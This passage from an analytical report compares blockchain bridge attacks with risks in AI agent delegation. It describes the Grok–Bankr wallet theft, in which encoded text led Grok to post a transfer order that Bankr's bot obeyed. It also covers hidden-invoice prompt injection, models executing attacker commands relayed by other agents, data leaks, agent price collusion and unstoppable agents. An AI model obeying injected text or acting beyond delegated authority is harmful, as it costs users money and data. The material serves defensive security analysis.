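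The practical importance of this mathematical argument depends on Θ. Ling and colleagues put the ratio between 1.2 and 14.3 for ten models, using published research because they couldn't observe hidden tokens. Even the best price would then be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 to 3.9 for one side. They also give much larger figures, up to 3,213, which include the extra cost of longer visible answers. A seller who charges by the visible token would be paid for that extra length, so those figures apply mainly to services with one fixed price. Such services are common, though, and the catalogue contained up to 2,835 with a fixed price and a variable computing cost.

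A seller can escape the dilemma by charging for hidden tokens as well, but the buyer then has to trust a count it can't check. This is the oracle problem again, because the seller is the only source of the data that determines the bill. Ling and colleagues suggest that secure hardware could count the hidden tokens and sign the result, although forged statements would be a risk here too. A seller can also cap the tokens per request, which limits the loss but doesn't make the price accurate.

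### What vendors have fixed

Developers have fixed several faults in the code. In February 2026 Coinbase merged a fix for errors that produced invalid signatures when an agent made several payments at once. In March the x402 project added a record of Solana payments in progress, which lists each payment for 120 seconds so that a facilitator does not process it twice. Ling and colleagues consider this a partial solution to the reuse problem and want an equivalent on Base and similar blockchains. Wang and colleagues report that the facilitators they contacted acknowledged the flaws and adopted mitigations, and that Coinbase was among those that made changes.

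The missing link between a payment and an item is a bigger job. Ling and colleagues reported their four implementation flaws to Coinbase in November 2025 and to Thirdweb in January 2026. Li and colleagues also reported the binding flaw to Coinbase, along with problems in settlement and in the registration of Bazaar listings. Neither paper describes a fix for binding. Ling and colleagues propose that buyers sign a fingerprint of the whole request in addition to the existing fields:

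σ = Sign(seller, amount, unique number, expiry, H(request))

USDC's contract, not x402, determines which fields a signed transfer contains, and it would reject a signature that covered an extra one. The buyer's software might get around this by deriving the transfer's unique number from the request. The existing signature would then cover the item indirectly, and the seller could recompute the number before delivering. Buyers, sellers and kit developers would all have to adopt the same method.

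x402 already has one example of tighter binding. According to Li and colleagues, a settlement contract for variable-price payments lets the buyer specify the facilitator and rejects anyone else who submits the authorization. The corresponding contract for fixed-price payments had no such check when they tested it. Sellers who installed an older kit also have to update it themselves, so a repair in the official code does not protect every service that runs on x402.

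## What happens when one agent acts on another's authority?

On 4 May 2026 a trading service called Bankr sent 3 billion DRB tokens, worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000, to a stranger. Bankr takes orders in ordinary language from posts on the social network X, and its bot treated a public post by Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, as an order from the wallet's owner. The transfer happened without anyone stealing a key. Most other evidence about agents acting on each other's authority comes from tests and arguments rather than real incidents.

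### Two bots and one wallet

Grok had a wallet because Bankr creates one for every X account that interacts with it. According to *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025), the wallet's money came from trading fees on DRB, a token that a user asked Grok to name in March 2025 and then launched through Bankr. Grok's wallet counted as the token's creator and collected the fees, which soon came to more than $600,000.

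xAI ran Grok, and Bankr ran the bot that read posts and sent transfers. Control of the wallet was less clear. Bankr's team said that whoever controls an X account also controls its wallet, and that Bankr doesn't hold the keys. Its founder, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said the wallet had no administrator at xAI, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. A wallet that had held hundreds of thousands of dollars therefore seems to have had no person in charge of it.

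CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* describes how the attacker posted encoded text, which Grok decoded in a public reply. The reply tagged Bankr's bot and asked for the transfer. Decoding text is harmless unless someone or something treats the result as an instruction. Bankr's design relied on the assumption that an account's owner approves whatever the account posts, which is reasonable for most people's accounts. But anyone on X can influence what Grok posts by asking it a question.

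Bankr had faced this problem before. On 7 March 2025, the day DRB launched, a user got Grok to hand over about 4 ether in fees, and Bankr stopped responding to Grok's posts. Bankr left that block out when it later rewrote its agent from scratch, then added a stricter one after the 2026 theft. It also pointed users to optional controls, such as a setting that stops the bot from acting on replies, but these could not have protected a wallet that nobody was managing. A spending limit or a list of approved recipients, enforced by ordinary code outside the language model, would have worked without an attentive owner.

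0xDeployer said 80% of the funds came back, which leaves $30,000 to $40,000 outstanding. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* records that the recipient soon sold the tokens and that linked funds were later "returned or converted". A group called the DRB Task Force disputes how voluntary the return was, saying the attacker offered the 80% only after the community obtained his personal details.

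Reports also differ about a membership token that allowed larger transfers from Grok's wallet. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker sent the token to the wallet as a gift, while CryptoSlate reports only that the attacker had identified the token in the wallet before the attack. If it was a gift, a stranger could enable larger transfers from someone else's wallet by sending it a token.

Bankr also confirmed in May 2026 that an attacker had accessed 14 of its users' wallets, and it promised to repay the users. Bankr was still investigating when BeInCrypto published *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*, so the theft isn't yet evidence about agents obeying one another.

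### The confused deputy

The Grok theft follows a pattern that programmers have known for decades. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns code into a form the computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own folder, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging notes.

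The same folder held Tymshare's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the notes. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the notes was correct until the operators gave the compiler its extra permission. From then on the compiler had authority from both the user and its operators, and no way to state which it was using. Tymshare first let programs choose between the two explicitly, but some applications needed more than two and the rules kept growing. Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and gives permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one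 for the billing file without already having one.

An AI agent often holds its operator's credentials, its user's permissions and access to several tools at once. An attacker might influence the account number, document or payment recipient that the agent acts on. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, classify prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy, because text from an untrusted source leads the agent to use the authority of the person it works for. They argue that before each action, a system should check what authority the agent has received and whether the content that prompted the action is entitled to use that authority.

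Grok and Bankr's bot were both confused deputies. Posts from Grok's account carried authority over the wallet, and the attacker used that authority by asking Grok a question. The bot then used its power to send transfers for someone with no claim on the money. Poly Network's manager contract failed in the same way when it replaced the bridge's keys on an outsider's instruction. A single agent can also be a confused deputy. EPFL's *How attackers persuade AI agents to break the rules* reports that Meta has admitted attackers tricked its AI support assistant into granting access to Instagram accounts.

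### Authority that cannot grow along the way

One remedy is to require that any authority used at a later step was granted at the first. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, sets this out mathematically. Let C₀ be the set of actions that the original request permits, and let C₁, C₂ and so on be the sets that pass to each later step. Each set must fit inside the one before it:

C₀ ⊇ C₁ ⊇ C₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Cₙ

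Cₙ therefore contains only what was already in C₀. An agent can pass on less than it received but never more, and a permission dropped at one step cannot return later. Each step must also carry proof that it continues the previous one, because otherwise an agent could attach a permission from an unrelated task.

Suppose Alice, who works in accounts, asks her assistant agent to summarise an invoice. Her request permits only reading, so C₀ = {read this invoice}. The supplier hid text in the invoice that leads the assistant to ask the company's payments agent for a $9,000 transfer. The payments agent has its own permission to pay any invoice up to $10,000.

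| Step | Authority from Alice's request | Agent's own credentials | If only credentials count | If authority must come from the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant reads the invoice | Read this invoice | Read all invoices, message other agents | Allowed | Allowed |
| Assistant asks for a payment | Read this invoice | The same | The payments agent accepts the request | The request carries permission to read and nothing else |
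| Payments agent sends $9,000 | Read this invoice | Pay any invoice up to $10,000 | The company loses $9,000 | Refused |

Every credential in the example is genuine, and each agent stays within its own limits. But a read-only task still leads to a payment if the payments agent's permission is the only thing anyone checks.

Gallo defines C₀ by what the requester may cause to happen, so Alice doesn't need to be able to make bank transfers herself. If she asks the assistant to pay the invoice and her job entitles her to order that payment, C₀ includes it, and the payments agent may use banking access that Alice lacks. The payments agent may also write to its own log, because record-keeping is its own job rather than part of Alice's request.

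Gallo proves that a system cannot be safe from confused deputies if its agents hold their own authority as well as authority from a request, and its checks look only at whether an agent holds a permission. Agents would be of little use without their own authority, so Gallo gives up the permission-only check. The system must then examine which request led to an action. Unique numbers, expiry times and named recipients already partly tie an action to its request, much as they tie a bridge message to one transfer.

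The proof assumes that nobody can forge the link between steps and leaves how to build that link to other work. Two practical problems remain. Companies describe permissions differently, so somebody has to translate "approve expenses" in one system into "send payment" in another, and an overly broad translation can add authority without appearing to break the rule. An agent can also misjudge why it is acting. If the payments agent settles all waiting invoices every Friday, hidden text might get the invoice into that batch. The payment would then look like part of the agent's routine rather than a result of Alice's request.

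The rule would have blocked the transfer in the Grok theft. The request began with a stranger who had no right to the wallet, so C₀ contained no permission to spend from it. To apply the rule, Bankr would have needed to trace Grok's post back to the stranger's. Grok and Bankr had no shared record of who had authorised what, but the link was visible because Grok's post was a public reply.

### Do models obey other agents more readily than people?

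Some researchers suspect that language models treat other agents as trusted colleagues. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested this in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), using a command that would give an attacker control of the computer running the agent. They gave models the command directly and also had another agent in the same system pass it on.

In the first version of the study, 7 of 17 models (41.2%) carried out the command when they received it directly, and 14 of 17 (82.4%) did so when it came from another agent. In a revised version with 18 models, 17 (94.4%) carried out the direct command and all 18 did so when it came from another agent. The revised test still shows that models obeyed harmful requests from other agents, but it gives almost no support to the first version's suggestion that they obey agents more readily than people.

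The first version also changed the model's instructions along with the source of the command. In the direct test, the researchers asked the model to judge whether the text was malicious and to act only if it seemed safe. In the test with two agents, the receiving agent was told only to carry out instructions from other agents and return the results. A model told to inspect a request may refuse it more often than a model told to obey, whoever sends it. A cleaner test would change only the sender's label and keep the role and wording the same.

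Older evidence suggests the opposite. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) found that most models sent more money to humans than to other agents in *trust games*, where a player decides how much to give a partner who may or may not return some of it. Sending money in a game differs from carrying out a command, and the models in both studies are now old. A safe design shouldn't depend on whether an agent trusts people or other agents more, since either can still deceive an agent that trusts both equally.

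### What agent software checks

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assume that an attacker already controls everything the model writes. A system passes their test only if an agent under that control still can't exceed the authority it received. They therefore tested the software around the model against four threats. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents' access, so they have a commercial interest in finding a gap.

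They first built a basic system based on common practice, in which agents pass one broad credential along unchanged and the model decides what to allow. All four attacks succeeded. This was almost guaranteed by the set-up, since nothing stopped a hijacked model from using its credential.

The study's more informative part covers products that developers use. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are toolkits for building systems of agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's authorization specification.

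| Threat | What the attacker does | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | Induces an agent to misuse authority it legitimately holds | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Token theft | Copies an agent's credential and uses it elsewhere | Not prevented | Partly prevented |
| Privilege escalation | Uses prompt injection to make an agent exceed its task | Not prevented | Not prevented |
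| Compromised sub-agent | Takes over a sub-agent with more access than it needs | Not prevented | Not prevented |

The table describes default settings. Developers can add their own checks, and none of the three toolkits is presented as an authorization system. MCP protects better against stolen tokens because it ties each token to a particular server, but it has no rule for narrowing permissions when one agent delegates to another. Dantuluri and Sundi cite an independent audit of LangGraph and two other toolkits, which found that none of them, by default, rechecked each action against its details, such as the amount or the recipient.

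Many live systems lack more basic protection. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet, in which over 40% offered their tools without checking who was connecting. The surveyors also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a common standard for granting one service access to another, and found at least one flaw in every one. These figures don't show how often attackers have used these weaknesses.

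Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a separate program that approves or refuses every action. It issues a narrower, short-lived token at each delegation and ties the token to the agent that receives it. The broker stopped all four attacks, along with 11 attempts to defeat its own checks, and it accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. (Random forgeries almost never get past a sound cryptographic signature, so the last figure confirms that the code works but says little about a skilled attacker.)

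The researchers also measured how many actions a hijacked sub-agent could take in 2,000 simulated tasks. With the shared credential it could take all 8,100 possible actions, but with the broker it could take only 1.5 on average. The size of that gap depends on how many actions the simulation included. The more useful result is that, with the broker, the damage no longer grows with the size of the company's systems. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so speed is no reason to leave the check out.

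One attack succeeded by design, because anyone who could impersonate an agent to the broker could also use that agent's stolen token. The broker therefore depends on a reliable way to identify agents. It also can't stop misuse within the limits of a task. If Alice has authorised payments to any supplier up to $10,000, hidden text can still cause a $9,000 payment to the wrong supplier. Dantuluri and Sundi have not yet tried the broker with a live model or inside any of the toolkits they criticise.

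### One integration, hundreds of companies

The largest real case of stolen delegated access came in August 2025, when attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from customers of Drift, a sales-chat product owned by Salesloft. Many businesses had connected Drift to their customer records at Salesforce, and each connection used a token that let Drift read those records without a password. Drift includes an AI chat agent, but the attack had little to do with AI. Google's threat researchers said in an early account that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

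Salesloft traced the break-in to its account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The attackers had access there between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Salesforce's systems accepted the tokens as genuine. The attackers searched the copied data for passwords and keys that could have given them access to other services. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens.

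No account of the theft suggests that anyone deceived a language model. An ordinary calendar or mailing tool with the same access would have failed in the same way. AI mattered mainly as a reason to install the product, and agents that need access to many services will give companies more such reasons. It mattered more that one supplier held working credentials for hundreds of customers. If the tokens had worked only from Drift's own systems, stolen copies would have been much less useful, and narrower permissions would have reduced what each token could expose. Neither measure would have stopped an attacker who remained inside Drift's systems and used the tokens from there.

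### Delegates that outlive their supervisor

Authority can also last longer than the task it was granted for. Suppose a supervising agent starts three sub-agents at 9:00 and gives each a token that works until 17:00. At 10:00 the user cancels the job and the supervisor stops. The sub-agents may be running on other companies' computers, and their tokens don't show that the job was cancelled. If each can spend $200 an hour, together they could spend up to $4,200 more before the tokens expire. Ronin's attacker similarly exploited a permission that was no longer needed, although in that case no agent was still using it.

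Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, explain why a cancellation may not reach every branch. Some tokens are popular because a service can check them without contacting a central authority. This makes them fast and lets them work when a network fails, but the service can't detect when one has been cancelled. Adding a central check solves this but gives up those advantages. Bhatia and Neuman support this point with reasoning alone and don't report a loss caused by a delegate left running.

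The simplest protection is to give tokens a short lifetime. If the tokens in the example lasted five minutes and only the supervisor could renew them, the sub-agents would lose their authority within five minutes of the supervisor stopping and could spend at most $50 between them. But a brief fault in the supervisor would also halt legitimate work. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes checking conditions each time an agent acts, because the contents of an ordinary token can't change after someone issues it. For example, a delegation might lapse after ten seconds or apply only inside a company's network.

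The designers also have to decide what a cancellation covers. Gallo lists three options: blocking new steps only, cancelling permissions already issued, or stopping the whole chain. Stopping the whole chain isn't always the safest option for the user. Bhatia and Neuman give the example of an assistant that pays a holding deposit on a flat and then passes the application to the letting agency's agent. That agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification, so a security monitor stops the job. This protects the user's data, but the user loses the deposit without having had any say.

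Bhatia and Neuman want each permission to carry instructions for undoing its effects, such as releasing a reserved payment, so that an agent at another company can follow them. Some effects, such as the lost deposit, can't be undone. In those cases, they propose that the system ask the user to decide before it stops. But the user may be asleep or offline, and the researchers don't know how to handle that.

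### What a record cannot show

A chain of agents can pass along both what the user authorised and how confident an earlier agent was that the user wanted the action. Agents can pass along permissions reliably. Suppose a user lets an assistant spend $500 on a trip. The assistant lets a booking agent spend $300 on a hotel, and the booking agent lets a payment agent send $280 to one named hotel. If each agent signs what it passes on, the payment agent can check that the chain begins with a person and that no step raised the limit.

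Confidence is harder to pass from one company to another. Bhatia and Neuman argue that a bare trust score can be worse than no score. The receiving company can't see the conversation behind the score or how the first company calculated it. It could ask for that evidence, but the evidence might include the customer's private messages. It also can't repeat the assessment without the original request, so it is left to accept the score on faith.

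Suppose an assistant sends a hotel's agent 100 bookings, each with a score of 0.9 for the probability that it matches what the customer wants. The hotel accepts any booking that scores above 0.8, so it accepts all 100 and expects about ten to be wrong. If the assistant's scores are too high and only 60 bookings are right, the hotel has accepted 40 wrong ones. Without the scores, it might have asked the customers to confirm.

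A bare score can be useful, as credit scores are to lenders who don't see everything behind them. But lenders later learn who repaid and can correct for a score that runs high. Bhatia and Neuman argue that intent can't be checked this way, because nobody can observe what a user originally wanted, and a user who doesn't complain may simply be tolerating the result. That seems too strong for companies that deal with each other regularly. Cancellations and refunds are imperfect evidence, but a hotel with 40 unhappy guests would soon notice. The argument is more convincing for strangers, and for rare, expensive actions where nobody has a history to check. Bhatia and Neuman limit their claim to scores that the receiver trusts naively, and they only conjecture that trust can't pass between companies without the evidence behind it.

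Bhatia and Neuman also object to the name of Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard and Google released in 2026. The standard ties an agent's purchase to limits that a person signed, such as the amount, the seller and the time. Software can verify that a purchase met those limits, but not that it was what the person meant, and Bhatia and Neuman worry that the name will lead auditors and customers to think it can verify both. They recommend reporting a pass or fail for the limits and a separate, openly uncertain estimate for intent.

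In the hotel example, hidden text on a travel site might steer the booking agent to a noisy hotel two hours from the user's meeting. The price is $280, every signature is valid, and each permission is narrower than the last. The records would show afterwards who passed on which authority, and the limits would hold the loss to $280, but neither would reveal that the user had wanted a different hotel. The system could ask the user to confirm every booking, but Bhatia and Neuman cite research in which people who saw too many security warnings began to approve them without reading them. They would therefore require more confidence before an agent takes an irreversible step.

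## Where does the comparison between bridges and AI agents break down?

Few papers discuss bridges and AI agents together, and most of those are about agents that use bridges. Agents can need safe bridges without failing in the same ways that bridges do. At least six differences limit what bridge history can show about agents, and some of them favour agents.

### What the published comparisons claim

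In the working paper *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) proposes a blockchain for governing companies' agents and plans to base a threat model on past bridge attacks, including those on Ronin, Wormhole and Nomad. Ruan would choose the check for each bridge transfer according to its value. Large transfers would need zero-knowledge proofs, medium ones would use light clients, and small, frequent payments between agents would use relayers.

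The design is a research plan that Ruan has yet to build or test, and it comes from a foundation that has its own token. A thief could get around the design's stronger checks by splitting $1 million into 10,000 payments of $100 and sending them all through the weakest one, so the small payments would need a cap on their combined value.

Other papers make narrower claims. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026) reviews 317 studies, systems and standards and describes bridges as places where risk concentrates when agents move money automatically. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents leave bridges' existing risks in place and may amplify them. It also sets out eight security properties for agents on blockchains and finds that no deployed system fully meets any of them.

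Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, come closest to comparing the structures. They argue that one agent's output can become another agent's instruction, or its reason to pay, so a local error can spread across platforms. They add that a blockchain can record who authorised an action but can't determine whether a model's reasoning was sound. All four papers support this part of their case with argument, not with measured losses from agents.

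### Stolen coins leave a gap, copied data does not

When a bridge pays out on a false message, coins leave the escrow, and anyone who compares the balance with the tokens in circulation can see the shortfall. A thief who copies a password or a customer list leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice until somebody uses the copy. Poly Network's attacker could return the coins, but the thieves who copied data through Drift could not prove that they had kept no copies.

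Agents can also leak data when no one is attacking them. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models summarised meetings between several parties and leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit instructions to protect it.

A spending cap limits how much money an agent can lose, as a rate limit does on a bridge, but it doesn't limit how much data the agent can leak. Suppose an agent can spend $100 a day and read 10,000 customer records. An attacker who controls it for an hour can take little more than $100 but might copy all 10,000 records in one message. Limiting the agent to 50 records a day would reduce the damage, although one of those 50 might contain a password that gives access to everything else.

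Reid and colleagues describe a better protection that keeps the data away from the agent. The agent works with placeholders, and a separate trusted program checks whether the agent may send each real value before filling it in. An attacker who hijacks the agent therefore finds little to copy.

A stolen agent credential can be easier to contain than a stolen blockchain private key. Alqithami points out that whoever holds a private key controls the assets, whereas an ordinary web service can issue a key with narrow permissions and cancel it later. The owner of a stolen private key has to move the funds before the thief does. A company can cancel an agent's stolen credential and issue a new one, but this won't retrieve anything the thief has already copied.

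### Agents have to interpret what they receive

A bridge contract compares fixed fields, such as the amount and the recipient, but an agent often has to work out what a message means. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes a booking agent an accurate note that leaves out the departure airport and ticket class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city.

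Nobody in this example forged or reused a message. A form with blank fields for the airport and the class would have made the booking agent stop and ask. The example is invented, but Reid and colleagues also cite a study in which miscoordination between agents accounted for roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems.

*Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of agent protocols, describes one called AITP that turns conversations into structured forms for payments and attestations. Binding works well for those forms but is much weaker for free text, because a signature on "book something near the venue" fixes the words but not what the receiving agent will do with them.

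Interpretation also changes what a disagreement between verifiers means. Honest bridge validators should reach the same answer from the same data, so a disagreement suggests a fault or an attack. But Xia and colleagues note that two honest validators running the same AI model can give different answers to the same input. Stopping at every disagreement might therefore halt the system too often, while ignoring disagreements would lose a useful warning.

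Agents can also accidentally create false evidence for each other. This happened in AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 model referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the others treated the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

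A relayer that reports a deposit nobody made causes a similar problem for a bridge. In both cases, the receiving system should trace a claim to its origin before acting on it. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with who created it and on what evidence, which would have exposed the empty file.

### Some payments can be reversed

When an agent pays by card, its user can usually dispute the charge. A bridge theft is normally permanent once the transactions are final, unless the thief returns the money or someone freezes it in time. Alqithami similarly contrasts web requests, which are reversible and where mistakes do little harm, with blockchain transactions, which are irreversible and where mistakes do more harm.

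However, that comparison uses a weather lookup as its example of a web request, which makes the web look safer than it is for agents. An agent can also use a web service to send a confidential email or delete a file, and no dispute procedure will undo that. With x402, an agent can make an irreversible payment as part of a web request. Whether somebody can undo an action matters more than which technology carries it.

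A reversal can also move the loss to someone else. A user whose agent was steered to the wrong hotel may get the money back through the card company, but the hotel may then lose the payment for a room it held in good faith. The hotel is then in the same position as a bridge that acts on a deposit before finality. In principle, the hotel could wait until the payment can no longer be disputed before it holds the room, but that can take months, and few guests would book that far ahead.

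*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) lists irreversibility among the defining features of cryptocurrencies, along with the ability to open an account without identifying oneself. A victim therefore has no refund and no known person to pursue. Large cryptocurrency payments need a delay or human approval beforehand because they can't be disputed afterwards the way card payments can.

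### Outsiders can rarely see an agent's permissions

In most of the configuration failures that Ahmadvand and colleagues studied, the weakness was already visible in public blockchain data. By contrast, an agent's permissions usually sit in a company's private systems, where customers and business partners can't inspect them. Even on blockchains, there is no settled way to publish them. Xia and colleagues catalogued six proposed Ethereum standards for delegation and permissions, and none had been finalized.

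Keeping an agent's permissions secret makes it harder for attackers to search for weakly protected agents. But it also prevents researchers from warning users, and business partners have to rely on the company's word. An independent auditor could inspect the permissions without publishing them, which would keep some of the benefit of making them public.

A delay on permission changes is also less useful when few people can see the changes. Nobody acted on the warning at Yala, even though it was on a public ledger. Inside a company, only staff can watch, and they may have far too many changes to review. Ruan cites a security firm's estimate that machine accounts outnumber human ones by 144 to 1. At that ratio, a company with 1,000 employees would have 144,000 machine accounts, and if one in 1,000 changed each day, staff would have 144 changes to review daily.

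Staff who face many requests are likely to stop reading them, so a delay suits only a few powerful permissions, such as the right to raise a spending limit. For the rest, automatic expiry is more reliable because it doesn't depend on staff paying attention.

### Nine models can amount to two votes

Bridge signers have failed together because they shared keys, data or software. An operator can fix much of this by choosing signers with separate systems. Companies that want independent AI verifiers face a harder problem, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

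Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about how one statement relates to another, such as whether it follows from it. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between the errors of any two. Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

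The nine-model panel's majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model. Kohli estimates that independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on about 29 of them, so raising the approval threshold to nine out of nine would still have let through a wrong answer about once in every 11 approvals.

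Other measurements point the same way:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.
- *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten forecasting agents running the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using different models raised this only to about 2.2.
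- *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 models, including GPT-5.5, all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems. That is about twice as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the overlap between pairs, so a measure based on pairs can understate how often a whole group fails together.

These tests used ordinary questions, and some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous wording or mistakes in the answer key. The tests also don't show how often one prompt injection would work on several models. But they do undermine the assumption that verifiers from different suppliers are independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting providers may overstate a system's diversity.

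A signing threshold is still useful if the approvers are of different kinds. For example, a payment might need approval from a language model, from an ordinary program that compares the invoice with the purchase order, and, above a certain amount, from a person. The program can have its own bugs, but it won't misread a persuasive sentence in the same way as the model. Using several different models gives weaker protection. AI Village did this, and the error about the contact list spread anyway.

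### Agents have lost far less, but they also handle less

Bridges have lost roughly 20,000 times as much money as the attacker took from Grok's wallet. This difference is weak evidence of how safe agents are, because they have had so little money to lose. The KelpDAO attacker's single withdrawal was worth more than five times all the x402 payments that Hodge counted. Bridges also pool many users' money in one escrow, whereas agents' funds are usually spread over many accounts.

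Dollar totals also leave out copied data. Nobody has published a reliable figure for what the Drift theft cost the hundreds of affected companies.

Some losses are also hard to attribute. Xia and colleagues discuss a February 2026 incident at Moonwell, a lending service that lost $1.78 million after a configuration error gave one token the wrong price. A developer had used Anthropic's Claude on a related code change, and the error went unnoticed through several rounds of review. Moonwell blamed the configuration, not AI-generated code. Either way, the loss came from a software development mistake, not a theft through an agent's spending powers.

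A spending cap restricts agents much less than bridges because agents make small payments. The average x402 payment was about 26 cents, so an agent with a cap of $5 a day could make about 19 of them. But an operator with 10,000 such agents could lose $50,000 a day if one message deceived them all, so the operator also needs a cap on the group's total spending.

### Who could impose a limit or a stop?

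A bridge's developers can write a limit and a stop into the contract that holds the money. Whether the same can be done for agents depends on how much governance the agents share. The table shows these two controls under each of the three tiers that Reid and colleagues use.

| Tier | Who could limit spending | Who could stop the agents |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The organisation, for all its agents | The organisation, for all its agents |
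| Federation | Each member for its own agents, and the shared platform for everyone if the rules allow | Each member for its own agents, while the platform could suspend a member |
| Open environments | Each operator for its own agents, and payment services for the payments they handle | Each operator, for its own agents only |

Within one organisation, the containment methods used for bridges apply almost unchanged to AI agents. Reid and colleagues recommend that stopping a supervising agent should also stop its sub-agents, that agents should shut down automatically after a set time, and that the platform should limit how many can run at once. They also warn that a company's system can extend beyond the organisation without the company realising it. If a customer sends an AI agent to deal with the company's chatbot, the system includes an agent the company can't control.

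In a federation, each member's spending limit adds to the total that can be lost. Suppose 20 companies each let their agents spend $10,000 a day on a shared marketplace. A fraud that deceives every company's agents could cost $200,000 a day, even though no company exceeds its own limit. The marketplace could set a joint limit of $50,000 a day, but the companies would first have to agree on who could raise it and who would have to wait once it was reached.

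Nobody can set such a ceiling in an open environment, because nobody knows how many operators there are or has authority over them all. Some blockchains have a group that can intervene, as Arbitrum's council did after the KelpDAO theft. The nearest equivalent for agents may be payment facilitators. A few of them handle most x402 traffic, so they could limit a large share of payments, but an operator could avoid their limits by using another facilitator.

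Allen and colleagues warn that combining agents with cryptocurrency could produce agents that nobody can stop. For instance, an agent might hold its own keys and pay for its own computing, with no operator willing or able to shut it down. This is a future risk, and they call for research into which of these threats are realistic. If such an agent appeared, other operators could still refuse its messages and limit their payments to it.

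### Harm without a false message

Bridge thefts may be a poor guide to some of the worst things groups of agents could do. A 2025 report by Hammond et al., which Ruan summarises, identifies three ways such groups fail, none of which requires a stolen key, a forged proof or a reused approval. Agents with compatible goals may miscoordinate, agents with opposing goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude.

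Suppose two sellers use agents to set their prices, and both agents settle on $12 for an item that would cost $10 if they competed. A buyer's agent with a limit of $15 per item makes 1,000 purchases and overpays by $2,000. Every offer is genuine, every payment matches its invoice, and no agent exceeds its authority, so binding, replay protection and finality checks would not detect a problem. The spending limit caps the price but doesn't show that it is unfair, and an emergency stop doesn't help until somebody notices the harm.

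The bridge catalogues could not have recorded failures in which agents collude or miscoordinate. Samiha and colleagues define each of their six patterns by the trust assumption that an attacker violated, but these failures may involve no attacker and no violated assumption. Their absence from bridge history therefore doesn't show that they are unlikely among agents.

The evidence that agents behave this way is still thin. Ruan cites a 2025 simulation of an economy called La Serenissima, in which 31.4% of agents behaved deceptively during crises and gained wealth 234% faster than the honest ones. The set-up did not explicitly reward deception, but if deceptive agents grew richer, the simulated economy rewarded it indirectly. Real markets have courts, reputations and customers who leave, so the percentages may not apply there. Xia and colleagues add that standard game theory is of limited help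 because it assumes that players' aims are known, while agents learn their strategies and may depart from what their operators intended.

Because of this objection, bridges can't serve as a general guide to how agents fail. But it does not weaken the narrower comparison, which is about how one platform checks evidence and authority from another. For example, a seller's agent that colludes on price can also accept the same receipt twice.

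Genuine messages have also caused harm at least once in the history of bridges. In the rush to leave Aave after the KelpDAO theft, every withdrawal was valid, but together they left other lenders unable to withdraw. Agents could start such a rush faster, and those running the same model might all react to the same news at once. A rate limit or a pause would slow them whatever their reasons, but it would also delay honest users, as it does on a bridge.
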